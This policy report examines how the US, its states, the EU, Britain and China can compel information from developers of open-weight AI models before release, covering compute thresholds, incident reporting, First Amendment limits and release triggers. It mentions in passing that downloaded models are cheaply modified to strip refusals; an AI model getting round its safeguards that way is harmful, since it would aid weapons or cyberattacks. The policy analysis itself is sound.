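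Federal agencies have some general powers to demand information. Under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the FTC can order a company to answer written questions about its business even if it does not suspect wrongdoing. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, about companion chatbots. The FTC could put similar questions to an American company about an open release, but the answers would take weeks, and the commission has no laboratory for testing models' weapons-related abilities. It would find it very hard to enforce an order against a foreign company that only uploads weights.

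### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

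Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework that explains how they handle catastrophic risks, include their risk assessments in the transparency reports, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. These developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

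SB 53 does not exempt open weights. It defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, which describes a download at least as well as an API. The safety framework it requires has to cover the security only of unreleased weights, so publishing weights does not in itself break the law. But the developer can publish its transparency report as late as release day, so California gets a record of the developer's tests but no time to run its own before anyone can download the model.

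New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers revised it to resemble California's law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and requires larger developers to register with the state. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California's law, the act has no exemption for open-weight models.

The Illinois legislature passed a similar bill, SB 315, shortly before June 2026. It differs mainly in requiring independent audits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Audits could be particularly useful for open models, because an auditor could check how thorough a developer's worst-case evaluation was. Illinois modelled its approach on the other two states, so the bill would presumably cover open releases by companies above the size limit.

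Neither California nor New York limits its law to American companies. A state would still have to persuade a court that it has jurisdiction over a foreign developer, which is easier if the developer sells access to people in the state than if it only uploads weights. New York could argue that an upload to Hugging Face, which has its headquarters in New York City, is a deployment there, but no court has ruled on this. Illinois would face the same problem with jurisdiction.

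### Models too small for the American threshold

Many foreign open models may escape the state laws because of how they are built. Modern open models usually activate only a small part of their weights for each token, which keeps training computation low. Moonshot reported that Kimi K2, from 2025, used 32 billion of its roughly 1 trillion weights per token and learned from 15.5 trillion tokens. The rule of thumb for training computation gives:

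6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10^24 operations

That is about 3 percent of the American threshold and 30 percent of the EU's.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is much larger. If it activated the same share of its 2.8 trillion weights, it would use about 90 billion per token, and training on 30 trillion tokens would take about 1.6 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 but only a sixth of the American one. The number of tokens is a guess, and reinforcement learning after the main training would add to the total. Even so, the strongest open-weight model of late 2026 could well fall outside every state law on frontier models.

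### The Great American AI Act and its successor

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* on 4 June. It would have required large frontier developers to publish a risk framework, submit to outside audits and not retaliate against whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Violations could cost up to $1 million a day, and the draft would have barred states from regulating model development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported.

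The draft would also have established CAISI in law, with $100 million a year for three years, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The centre's duties would have included evaluating AI systems from foreign competitors, which it already does by downloading their weights.

The sponsors then turned the frontier-model provisions into a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced on 23 July. It was still pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill divides developers into three groups, and each larger group also has the duties of the smaller ones.

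| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | A public report with each new model, and incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Registration, a published risk framework, a yearly outside audit and regular reports on internal use |
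| Very large frontier | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Continuing review by a licensed outside body, which reports at least every six months |

The spending test seems aimed at companies rather than universities. But a developer must also meet the revenue test to leave the lowest group, so a well-funded laboratory that gave away its models and earned almost nothing would stay there.

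The FRONTIER Act has no exemption for open weights. Like the June draft, it lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in deployment significant enough to require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that launched a covered model on its own service and published the weights later, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, would have to publish one report at the launch and normally another by the day it published the weights. As in California, the second report and the weights could appear together.

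The Commerce Department could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) presents this as a way to keep the rules focused on developers whose work poses catastrophic risks. But as training becomes more efficient, dangerous models are likely to appear further below the threshold, where officials could not apply the rules to them.

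The bill also contains a version of the marginal-risk test. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can already find in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer could therefore excuse its model's answers about pathogens by showing that a textbook contains the same information, but not by showing that DeepSeek's model gives the same answers. That would help with the accumulation problem, in which each open release makes the next one look harmless. The developer might still have a defence, because another clause counts help with weapons only if it "is not publicly available", and help from a model anyone can download for free arguably is.

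The bill's incident-reporting rule could burden open developers because it counts any unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident. Moonshot's licence lets anyone modify Kimi K3.1 Pro, so an altered copy would usually be authorised. But if another company's licence forbade people from removing safeguards, the bill, read literally, would require that company to report each uncensored copy within 72 hours of learning about it. A developer could avoid these reports by writing a more permissive licence, which the sponsors probably did not intend to encourage.

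In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with the possibility of renewal. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, the order would also cover fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions, and later models trained largely on the original's answers. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate ones could bring up to ten years in prison.

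Such an order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knew about the order and acted with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the FRONTIER Act "a visibility bill at heart", which is a fair description for open models because, after publication, the bill would give officials much more information than control.

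The bill covers developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" and does not require them to be American. It would probably cover a foreign company that only uploaded weights for Americans to download, but only if the company's model passed the 10^26 threshold. The bill would also stop states from enforcing most of their own rules on frontier developers' risk disclosures, audits and incident reports.

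### A bill that would require access before release

Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the American AI Security Act would let the government test a model before its release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. MeriTalk reports that developers of covered models would have to give the NSA access to the model, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

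The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the agency's recommendations, which makes the bill close to a licensing scheme. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy the model anyway.

This default protects companies from endless delay, but it means that finishing reviews on time depends on the agency having enough staff. If the NSA could review five models a month and companies submitted eight, three could reach the public each month without a finished review. A full 60-day review would also last longer than the gap between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and the bill would require another review before a substantially changed model could be deployed.

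MeriTalk mentions no exemption for open weights. The Commerce Department would write the rules on covered models and would have to settle how the duty applies to a foreign developer that only uploads weights. Such a developer would have to send an unreleased model to an American intelligence agency, and a Chinese company would probably refuse.

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Unless it acts very quickly, both bills will lapse then and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

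### The EU's open-source exemption

Since 2 August 2025, the EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Developers must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties but must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information, and let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines exclude licences that restrict use above a certain number of users or require a separate commercial licence for some purposes. Moonshot requires an agreement from larger companies that sell access to Kimi K3.1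 Pro, so that model would probably not qualify.

The exemption does not apply if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model does if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less compute, based on factors such as their abilities or number of users. The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce any systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

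It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the computation threshold, or of learning that it will reach it. Companies plan large training runs in advance, so the Commission could receive notice months before the weights are released, while the developer can still change its plans.

A person who alters an open model rarely takes on these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, the duties normally apply only if the alteration uses more than a third as much computation as the original training. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so most people who post uncensored models on Hugging Face have no duties under the general-purpose rules.

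### The Commission's powers over a model

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can order a developer to hand over documents and answer questions. If the answers are insufficient, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand technical access, which may include source code. It can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

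The Commission can download an open-weight model without requesting access. Its power to question developers is more valuable, because it can ask about details of training that the weights don't reveal. Its power to withdraw a model is much weaker once other people have copies.

The AI Act applies to foreign developers that place models on the European market, and its preamble lists direct downloads as one way of doing so. The Act therefore covers a company in Beijing that only uploads weights for Europeans to download. The company also needs a representative in the EU, unless its model qualifies as open source and poses no systemic risk. A developer can avoid these duties by clearly excluding Europe, but a company that then builds the model into a European product takes them on.

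Some developers have promised more than the Act spells out. Signatories to the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to send the Commission a report on a systemic-risk model, normally by the time they release the model. The French open developer Mistral signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused.

The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, too short to judge how they work against open developers. An older case under European privacy law suggests what could go wrong. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it had used such data for training. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Within days, the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The order targeted the chatbot service, and Italians could still download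 the weights.

DeepSeek would have a weaker argument under the AI Act, because offering a model for download is enough for the law to apply to a developer. But a company could still refuse to answer despite its legal duty, and the Commission would need some way to collect a fine if that company had no European assets.

### Britain's reliance on cooperation

No British law requires a frontier developer to notify UK AISI of a release, send it test results or give it access to a model. The institute depends on agreements with companies and on models the public can use or download. The government promised in July 2024 to legislate for the most powerful models but had introduced no such bill by September 2026.

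Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, was one of 16 companies that made voluntary safety commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, which Britain co-hosted. The companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and to share more sensitive information with trusted parties, including their home governments. Z.ai's home government is China's, so the commitment gives UK AISI no right to an early copy.

Under their general powers, the Information Commissioner's Office can demand information about how a company handles personal data, and the media regulator Ofcom can question online services about illegal content. These powers can reach some foreign companies, but neither British regulator can use them to demand a test of whether an open model could help someone build weapons. A foreign developer that only uploads weights has no legal obligations to UK AISI.

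### China's filing rules

China's rules focus on services. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer AI-generated content to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, companies register a chatbot before they open it to the public.

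Officials can also inspect a service. The company must then explain where its training data came from, how much there was, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works. On paper, this entitles the Chinese government to more information about training than any US law in force gives the US government. The authorities can issue warnings, order changes or suspend a service, and other laws allow fines.

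A 2024 technical standard, which China has since made a national standard, describes the tests in detail. Companies need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In sample tests, the service must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. Most of the standard's 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, privacy, commercial violations and accuracy. A model could pass these tests and still help with a cyberattack after someone removed its refusals.

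Publishing weights on Hugging Face does not in itself count as providing a public service in mainland China, so it does not trigger the filing rules. The leading Chinese open developers are still subject to those rules because they also run chatbots there. The regulator therefore knows these companies well, but it assesses the chatbots with their safeguards in place, not the modified models that someone could make from the downloaded weights.

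The filing rules also don't cover a foreign developer that only uploads weights. Chinese companies have more difficulty using its model in a public-facing service, because under the 2024 standard they were supposed to build only on registered models.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who is covered | Are open weights exempt? | What developers must share | When | Penalty | Does it reach a foreign uploader? |
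|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with heavier duties above 10^25 operations | Partly, but not if the model poses systemic risk | Training summary, plus notice, incidents and answers to the Commission | Notice within two weeks of the threshold; other information at release or on request | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | No | Transparency report and incidents; larger firms add a risk framework | At release; incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation for larger firms | Possibly |
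| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | No | Much the same, plus registration | At release; incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Possibly |
| US order of June 2026 | Developers that volunteer | Yes, according to press reports | Access to models with advanced hacking ability | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | None | No |
| UK practice | Companies that agree to cooperate | No separate rule | Whatever the company agrees to share | By agreement | None | No |
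| China's interim measures | Public AI services in mainland China | Publishing weights alone is outside the rules | Security assessment, algorithm filing and details of training data | Around launch and on inspection | Warnings, suspension or fines | No |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three groups | No | Public report and incidents; larger firms add audits | At release; incidents within 72 hours | $1 million a day, or $10 million for breaking an emergency order | Probably, above the threshold |
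| American AI Security Act (proposed) | Models that the Commerce Department defines as covered | No exemption reported | Model access, training details, safety tests and deployment plans | Before release, for 30 days plus a possible 30 | Release generally depends on following NSA recommendations | Depends on the department's rules |

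## Should governments be able to compel information from open developers?

The European Commission can already question the developers of the largest open-weight models, so the dispute over new powers to compel information is mainly American. It is often confused with a dispute about bans. In July 2026, after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, reports suggested that US officials might bar American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Twenty-five companies and industry groups objected in an open letter, which Nvidia published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). But a developer that has to report on a model to the government can still publish it, so objections to a ban don't necessarily apply to a reporting requirement.

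### The parties and their interests

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the letter in a statement on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and that those without dangerous abilities were a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker ones. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain from anything that slowed free competitors. The law firm Mishcon de Reya calls his position defensible in principle but points out that it comes from a well-funded frontier company.

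Representative Josh Gottheimer, who is not a developer, also favours compulsion. He said in the *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) that companies must share dangerous models with the government before release and that this "shouldn't be optional".

Jensen Huang of Nvidia is the best-known defender of open models. When he shared the letter, he wrote that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026). In Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), he argued that relying on one closed model would give attackers a single target. He acknowledged his commercial interest, saying that "free AI should be great for chips". Nvidia also supplies OpenAI and Anthropic, as Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) notes, so it profits from closed models too. He objects to bans and restricted access rather than to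 reports to the government.

The developers who signed the letter, including Meta, Mistral and Reflection, concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They oppose "premature restrictions" but support rigorous testing and protections based on demonstrated harm. Thinking Machines, another open developer, proposes to start with a monitored API and widen access only when the evidence supports it, according to SmarterX.

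OpenAI has taken both sides. It later signed the letter, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang's first-ever post on X is in defense of open access*, but it had also joined Anthropic in warning policymakers about powerful open models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Roetzer, a commentator quoted by SmarterX, thinks agreement between such fierce rivals deserves attention. Their agreement is weaker evidence, though, because both companies compete with free models.

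The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers government restriction a greater risk than open models because restriction could harm innovation and liberty. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members have an interest in cheap models, urged Congress in December to preserve access to open-weight models, citing their lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

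Civil society groups disagree. The Knight Institute, which defends free speech, supports a California law that requires developers to describe their training data (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). A coalition of 28 scholars and groups also filed a brief supporting the law (Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, *xAI LLC v. Bonta*, 2026). But Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

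### Arguments for compulsion

Amodei argues that because developers can't recall published weights, anyone who wants to act on a model's dangers should learn about them before publication. The letter's signatories agree that weights can't be recalled, but reply that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Amodei thinks biology could be different, because a model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while a country would need years to build its defences. He wants testing before release to settle such questions.

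Testing can settle only part of this disagreement, because it can show what a model knows about viruses but not how quickly a country could vaccinate its people. But both sides also make factual claims about what models can do, and nobody can check those claims before release without the developer's help. This is a convincing argument for requiring early notice and access. It does not justify requiring reports that may arrive on release day, which is all that California requires. It is also a weak argument when a model is no more dangerous than one people can already download.

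Gottheimer mainly argues that voluntary schemes miss the companies that decline to take part. He credits Anthropic with cooperating over Mythos but says the government can't trust every developer to do the same. Sean Cairncross, the US National Cyber Director, prefers a flexible framework that encourages companies to share information (reported by The Straits Times). This approach has merit, because a company that fears penalties may let its lawyers decide how little to disclose.

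But the companies that decline are unlikely to be a random sample. If nine out of ten developers volunteer, the tenth may be the one with a worrying test result or no safety team. The scheme could cover 90 percent of developers but much less than 90 percent of the risk. Gottheimer is right about developers that American law can reach, but a company that can safely ignore an American law would presumably ignore a voluntary request too.

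Another argument is that open models should not escape reviews that closed models undergo. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. But Axios pointed out that the government had no detailed standards for American models in July. Closed developers also still submit to tests voluntarily. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration exempted open weights because it wants American companies to release more of them.

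This argument is weak as a complaint about fairness, because nobody forces the closed companies to take part, but it is stronger as an argument about safety. If testers find a flaw in a closed model after launch, the company can still fix it, but the exemption covers open models, for which a late discovery is least useful. Even the Cato Institute's view that policy should not favour one type of model counts against exempting open weights, though Cato would presumably prefer to exempt everyone.

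The last argument for compulsion is that reporting costs less than restriction and can show whether restriction is necessary. Amodei says the risk of open models "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". To illustrate what testing could be worth with invented numbers, suppose developers plan 50 releases, each worth $100 million to the public, and one of them would also cause $2 billion of harm.

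| Policy | Benefits | Harm | Cost of reports | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all 50 | $5 billion | $2 billion | None | $3 billion |
| Ban all 50 | None | None | None | None |
| Require a $5 million report on each and stop the harmful one | $4.9 billion | None | $250 million | $4.65 billion |

Stopping the harmful model is worth $1.9 billion and the reports cost $250 million, so reports that always identified that model would add a net $1.65 billion. They would still be worth their cost if they led someone to stop it only 14 percent of the time. False alarms would raise that percentage, since each one would cost the public $100 million. The calculation also assumes that, after a report, the developer agrees to wait or the law can make it wait.

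The Cato Institute objects to the licensed auditors and daily penalties in the draft Great American AI Act. Such requirements can make compliance expensive, which is a reason to keep reports short. But a short notice still costs a developer far less than a blocked release.

### Arguments against it

Huang and the letter's signatories say that outsiders can examine an open model and find its weaknesses. If so, a government can test the weights instead of making the developer report on them. This is largely true for measuring a model's abilities after release, and a law that only collected benchmark scores at that stage would achieve little. But testing published weights does not help a government assess unpublished models or learn how a developer trained its model.

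A harder problem is that most leading open developers are abroad. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, says a regulator for AI would "handicap the U.S. relative to China", which would not accept the same limits. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’*, replies that some of China's AI rules are already stricter than American ones. This is only partly relevant, because those rules concern data labelling and AI-generated content, not tests for weapons-related abilities. Amodei himself says testing would have to be global, including China, to be effective. He hopes Beijing would cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

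Sacks is right that an American law would leave out much of the risk, but he probably exaggerates how much it would handicap American open developers. In mid-November, the best American open models were far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. If full reviews applied only to models that outperformed existing open ones in a dangerous field, American open developers would rarely face one. For the same reason, the law would do little for security until they caught up.

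Cairncross also warns that rules would be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials finished writing them. Computation thresholds and lists of required tests do age quickly, but a duty to give 30 days' notice or to answer questions doesn't depend on any particular technology. Flexible schemes can also be slow. Officials took nine weeks to produce the voluntary framework Cairncross was defending, and both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out during that time.

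Sacks calls such a regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences, and predicts long queues of models waiting for approval. His fear that reporting would grow into licensing is reasonable, because some supporters of reporting want licensing too. In a June essay, Amodei wrote that releases of unsafe models "should be blocked or reversed", according to Open Magazine's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Tougher AI Regulations Beyond Transparency*. Gottheimer's bill would combine access for government testers with a near-veto over deployment.

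One duty does not have to lead to the other, however. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state then passed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Congress could likewise state that a developer needs no approval to publish once it has filed its report. A later Congress could remove that protection only by vote.

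Confidential data can also leak, and a file on how every leading company trains its models and filters its data would be a valuable target for spies. This risk is a good reason for governments to collect only what officials will use, test models on the developer's own machines where possible, and delete sensitive material on a fixed date. It is a weak objection to requiring a notice that contains only a release date and the total computation used.

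Sacks also accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it promotes rules that only large companies can easily follow. Amodei answers that Anthropic has favoured exemptions for companies with low revenue or low training costs. Those exemptions help universities and small firms, but do less for a mid-sized company that wants to compete at the frontier. A $5 million evaluation would cost a start-up with $50 million in annual revenue a tenth of that revenue, whereas Anthropic's annual revenue rate was about $65 billion last summer, according to Kahn. A government could remove much of the large companies' advantage by paying for the evaluations itself.

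### American law on compelled disclosure

A US law that makes a company publish information regulates the company's speech, so the company can challenge it under the First Amendment. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts use for such challenges.

| Test | When courts use it | What the law must satisfy | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
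| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone says | It serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it | The law fails |
| *Central Hudson* | For commercial speech | It directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary | It can go either way |
| *Zauderer* | For factual, uncontroversial commercial disclosures | It is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome | The law survives |

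Courts used to apply the *Zauderer* test to most factual disclosures by businesses. The test's scope became less certain in 2018, when the Supreme Court struck down notices that California required from crisis pregnancy centres, holding that they were not "uncontroversial" because they concerned abortion. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, later upheld a warning about radiation from mobile phones. But courts have rejected warnings about cancer risks from two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the danger. A required warning about an AI model's dangers could face the same objection.

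California's training-data law, AB 2013, is the first major test for AI. It requires developers to post a general summary of the data they used. Elon Musk's xAI sued, while OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries without suing. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law, but he applied the *Central Hudson* test and warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit.

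Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements. The investment firm a16z, which signed the letter in defence of open models, gives a similar account of the law. By this standard, a duty to disclose how much computation was used to train a model should be fairly safe legally. A duty to say whether the model poses a "catastrophic risk" is less safe, because the developer has to give an opinion in the government's terms. Asking for the model's score on a named test would avoid some of that difficulty.

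Open developers may have another defence. The two more lenient tests apply to commercial speech, which the Supreme Court has described as speech that proposes a transaction. A company that sells access to its model clearly offers a transaction, but a non-profit that gives its weights away could argue that it does not. If a court agreed, it could apply strict scrutiny to a requirement that the non-profit file the same form as a closed company.

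Confidential reports avoid most trade-secret objections, but not all free-speech objections. xAI also argues that AB 2013 takes its property by making it publish trade secrets. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains that such a claim depends partly on whether the company could reasonably have expected secrecy when it developed the information. A law that covers only future models is therefore easier to defend than AB 2013, which reaches back to 2022. Confidentiality also makes a successful claim less likely. As a compromise, SB 53 lets companies remove trade secrets from what they publish, though Lawfare warns that such redactions may weaken transparency laws.

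A confidential report can still raise a speech problem because it can force a company to express an opinion. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California rule that made online businesses assess the risks their products posed to children. The state would have kept those assessments confidential, but the court still applied strict scrutiny because businesses had to form and write down opinions about harmful content. Revision Legal's *9th Circuit* interprets another 2024 decision, on social media companies' moderation policies, as a limit on compulsory reports to state agencies too.

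Requiring developers to hand over existing records is probably safer legally. Agencies regularly use subpoenas and inspections to get business documents, and courts mostly ask whether the demand is relevant and not too burdensome. Requiring raw test results or access to a model looks more like this than like forcing a developer to write about risk. No court has yet decided the question for a frontier model.

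Moonshot probably could not make these speech arguments, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. American developers, which are easier to regulate in practice, therefore have a stronger constitutional defence.

### Five designs compared

| Design | What the government could learn | Objections it meets | Objections that remain |
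|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreements | Whatever each company agrees to share | Ageing rules, licensing, compelled speech | Some companies will decline |
| Legal protection in return for disclosure | Security threats and independent test results | Cost to developers, compelled speech | It offers foreign developers little, and incumbents may gain |
| Duties above a threshold | Notice, model access, test results and training facts | Companies that decline, burden on small developers | Foreign reach, ageing thresholds, growth into licensing |
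| Conditions on hosting or public purchasing | Standard facts about each model and its origin | Foreign reach, in part | Developers can use other sites or customers |
| Exchange between testing institutes | What another government has found or obtained | Foreign reach, repeated paperwork | Governments may not trust each other |

Voluntary agreements are the easiest to change when the technology changes. They would bind American companies a little more if the promises were public. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, so a company that advertised 30 days of government access and then refused it might face a complaint. But most of the leading open developers are Chinese and have little reason to make such a promise to Washington.

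Governments can also offer protection from antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to coordinate their business decisions. Employees of AI companies often say that their lawyers discourage cooperation on security for this reason, according to Just Security. A bipartisan bill in Congress would let AI companies share information about AI security risks and agree to delay dangerous models if they gave written notice first. The bill follows a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, according to the office of Rep. George Whitesides. It would allow disclosure but not require it. Google, which would benefit from the protection, has endorsed the bill.

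The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes requiring companies that claim this protection to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model has passed an independent risk evaluation. This would produce test results before release without forcing any company to take part. It would appeal mostly to closed American companies that want to cooperate against distillation, and hardly at all to Moonshot, which US officials accuse of distilling American models. A fixed schedule could also pressure evaluators to approve a model on time. The Manhattan Institute admits that the range of models strong enough to beat Chinese ones and still safe to publish may be narrow.

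Duties that apply above a threshold can produce the most information from companies within reach of the law. Congress could make the threshold less likely to become outdated by letting officials raise or lower it. Bessent's alternative is an independent regulator in which the companies would have a significant say, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. It could probably update its rules quickly, but the largest companies might shape them to suit themselves.

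New duties became more likely in November 2026, when Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and override only weaker state laws. It also reports that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reporting. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier developers but cautions that divided government makes any law uncertain.

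A government could reach a foreign company that only uploads weights by setting conditions on the platforms that host them. It might require Hugging Face to collect a short form with every very large model, listing its training computation, its parent model and the tests its developer had run. The House Homeland Security Committee complains that companies can adapt and rename a model without disclosing its origin, and requiring uploaders to name the parent model would help when they are honest. A developer that objected could publish on ModelScope instead, though that would be somewhat less convenient for its Western users.

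Public purchasing gives governments similar leverage. The committee's joint report recommends keeping Chinese models out of federal systems and contract work, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them (MeriTalk). A ban based on nationality gives Moonshot no reason to disclose anything, because it loses the sale either way. It would have a reason if agencies could buy only models with specified test results, though perhaps not a strong one, since it has many other customers.

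Sharing information between testing institutes could help with developers that answer to only one government. Britain and the United States have already tested Kimi K3 together. Unlike its testing partners, the EU has the legal power to question a developer in Beijing about its training, and it could share the answers. The AI Act allows the Commission to share confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement. UK AISI and its American counterpart are testing bodies rather than regulators, so the two governments might have to name other agencies to receive the information. Sharing would also depend on Moonshot, Kimi K3's developer, answering the Commission's questions.

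## When would restricting a release be justified?

A government that learns of a dangerous ability before release must still decide whether the danger justifies withholding the weights from the public. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) was the first full official answer to that question. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had called for the report, and the agency received 332 public comments before writing it.

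NTIA compared three policies: restricting open weights, promoting them, or monitoring them and preparing to step in. It chose the third. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out permanently.

### Indicators, thresholds and responses

Under NTIA's plan, the government would keep a file on each risk, with at least one indicator, a threshold for each indicator and a set of possible responses. An appendix to the report has a template. Some indicators are technical, such as how well AI agents can affect the world outside their own software. Others are social, such as how many people use a system or how easily someone could obtain the materials for an attack. If an indicator reached its threshold, NTIA proposed only that the government should "consider intervening", so a ban would not be automatic.

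The most useful indicators give warning before an open model becomes dangerous. NTIA therefore wanted audits of the best closed models, since open models tend to match their abilities later. It called this capability lag the "policymaking runway". The possible responses ranged from making platforms remove restricted weights to banning all public access to a model, including through an API. NTIA thought such measures would heavily burden open developers, and would consider them only if the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits.

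The US government's published work suggests that it has built only part of this. NTIA said in 2024 that the government could not yet monitor or respond to many of the risks. CAISI has since tested several open models and estimated how far one of them lagged. But Tse and colleagues wrote in 2026 that nobody had set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. Officials may have secret thresholds, but developers can't plan around them.

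### How to design a trigger

A usable trigger for restricting a release specifies the ability of concern, a test for it, and a response decided in advance. It also includes a margin for what other people might add to the model after release. The table gives two hypothetical examples.

| | Hacking | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Taking over a small company's network without human help | Guiding a novice through making a known virus |
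| Test | A simulated attack on a network of 20 machines | Unpublished laboratory problems that experts have also tried |
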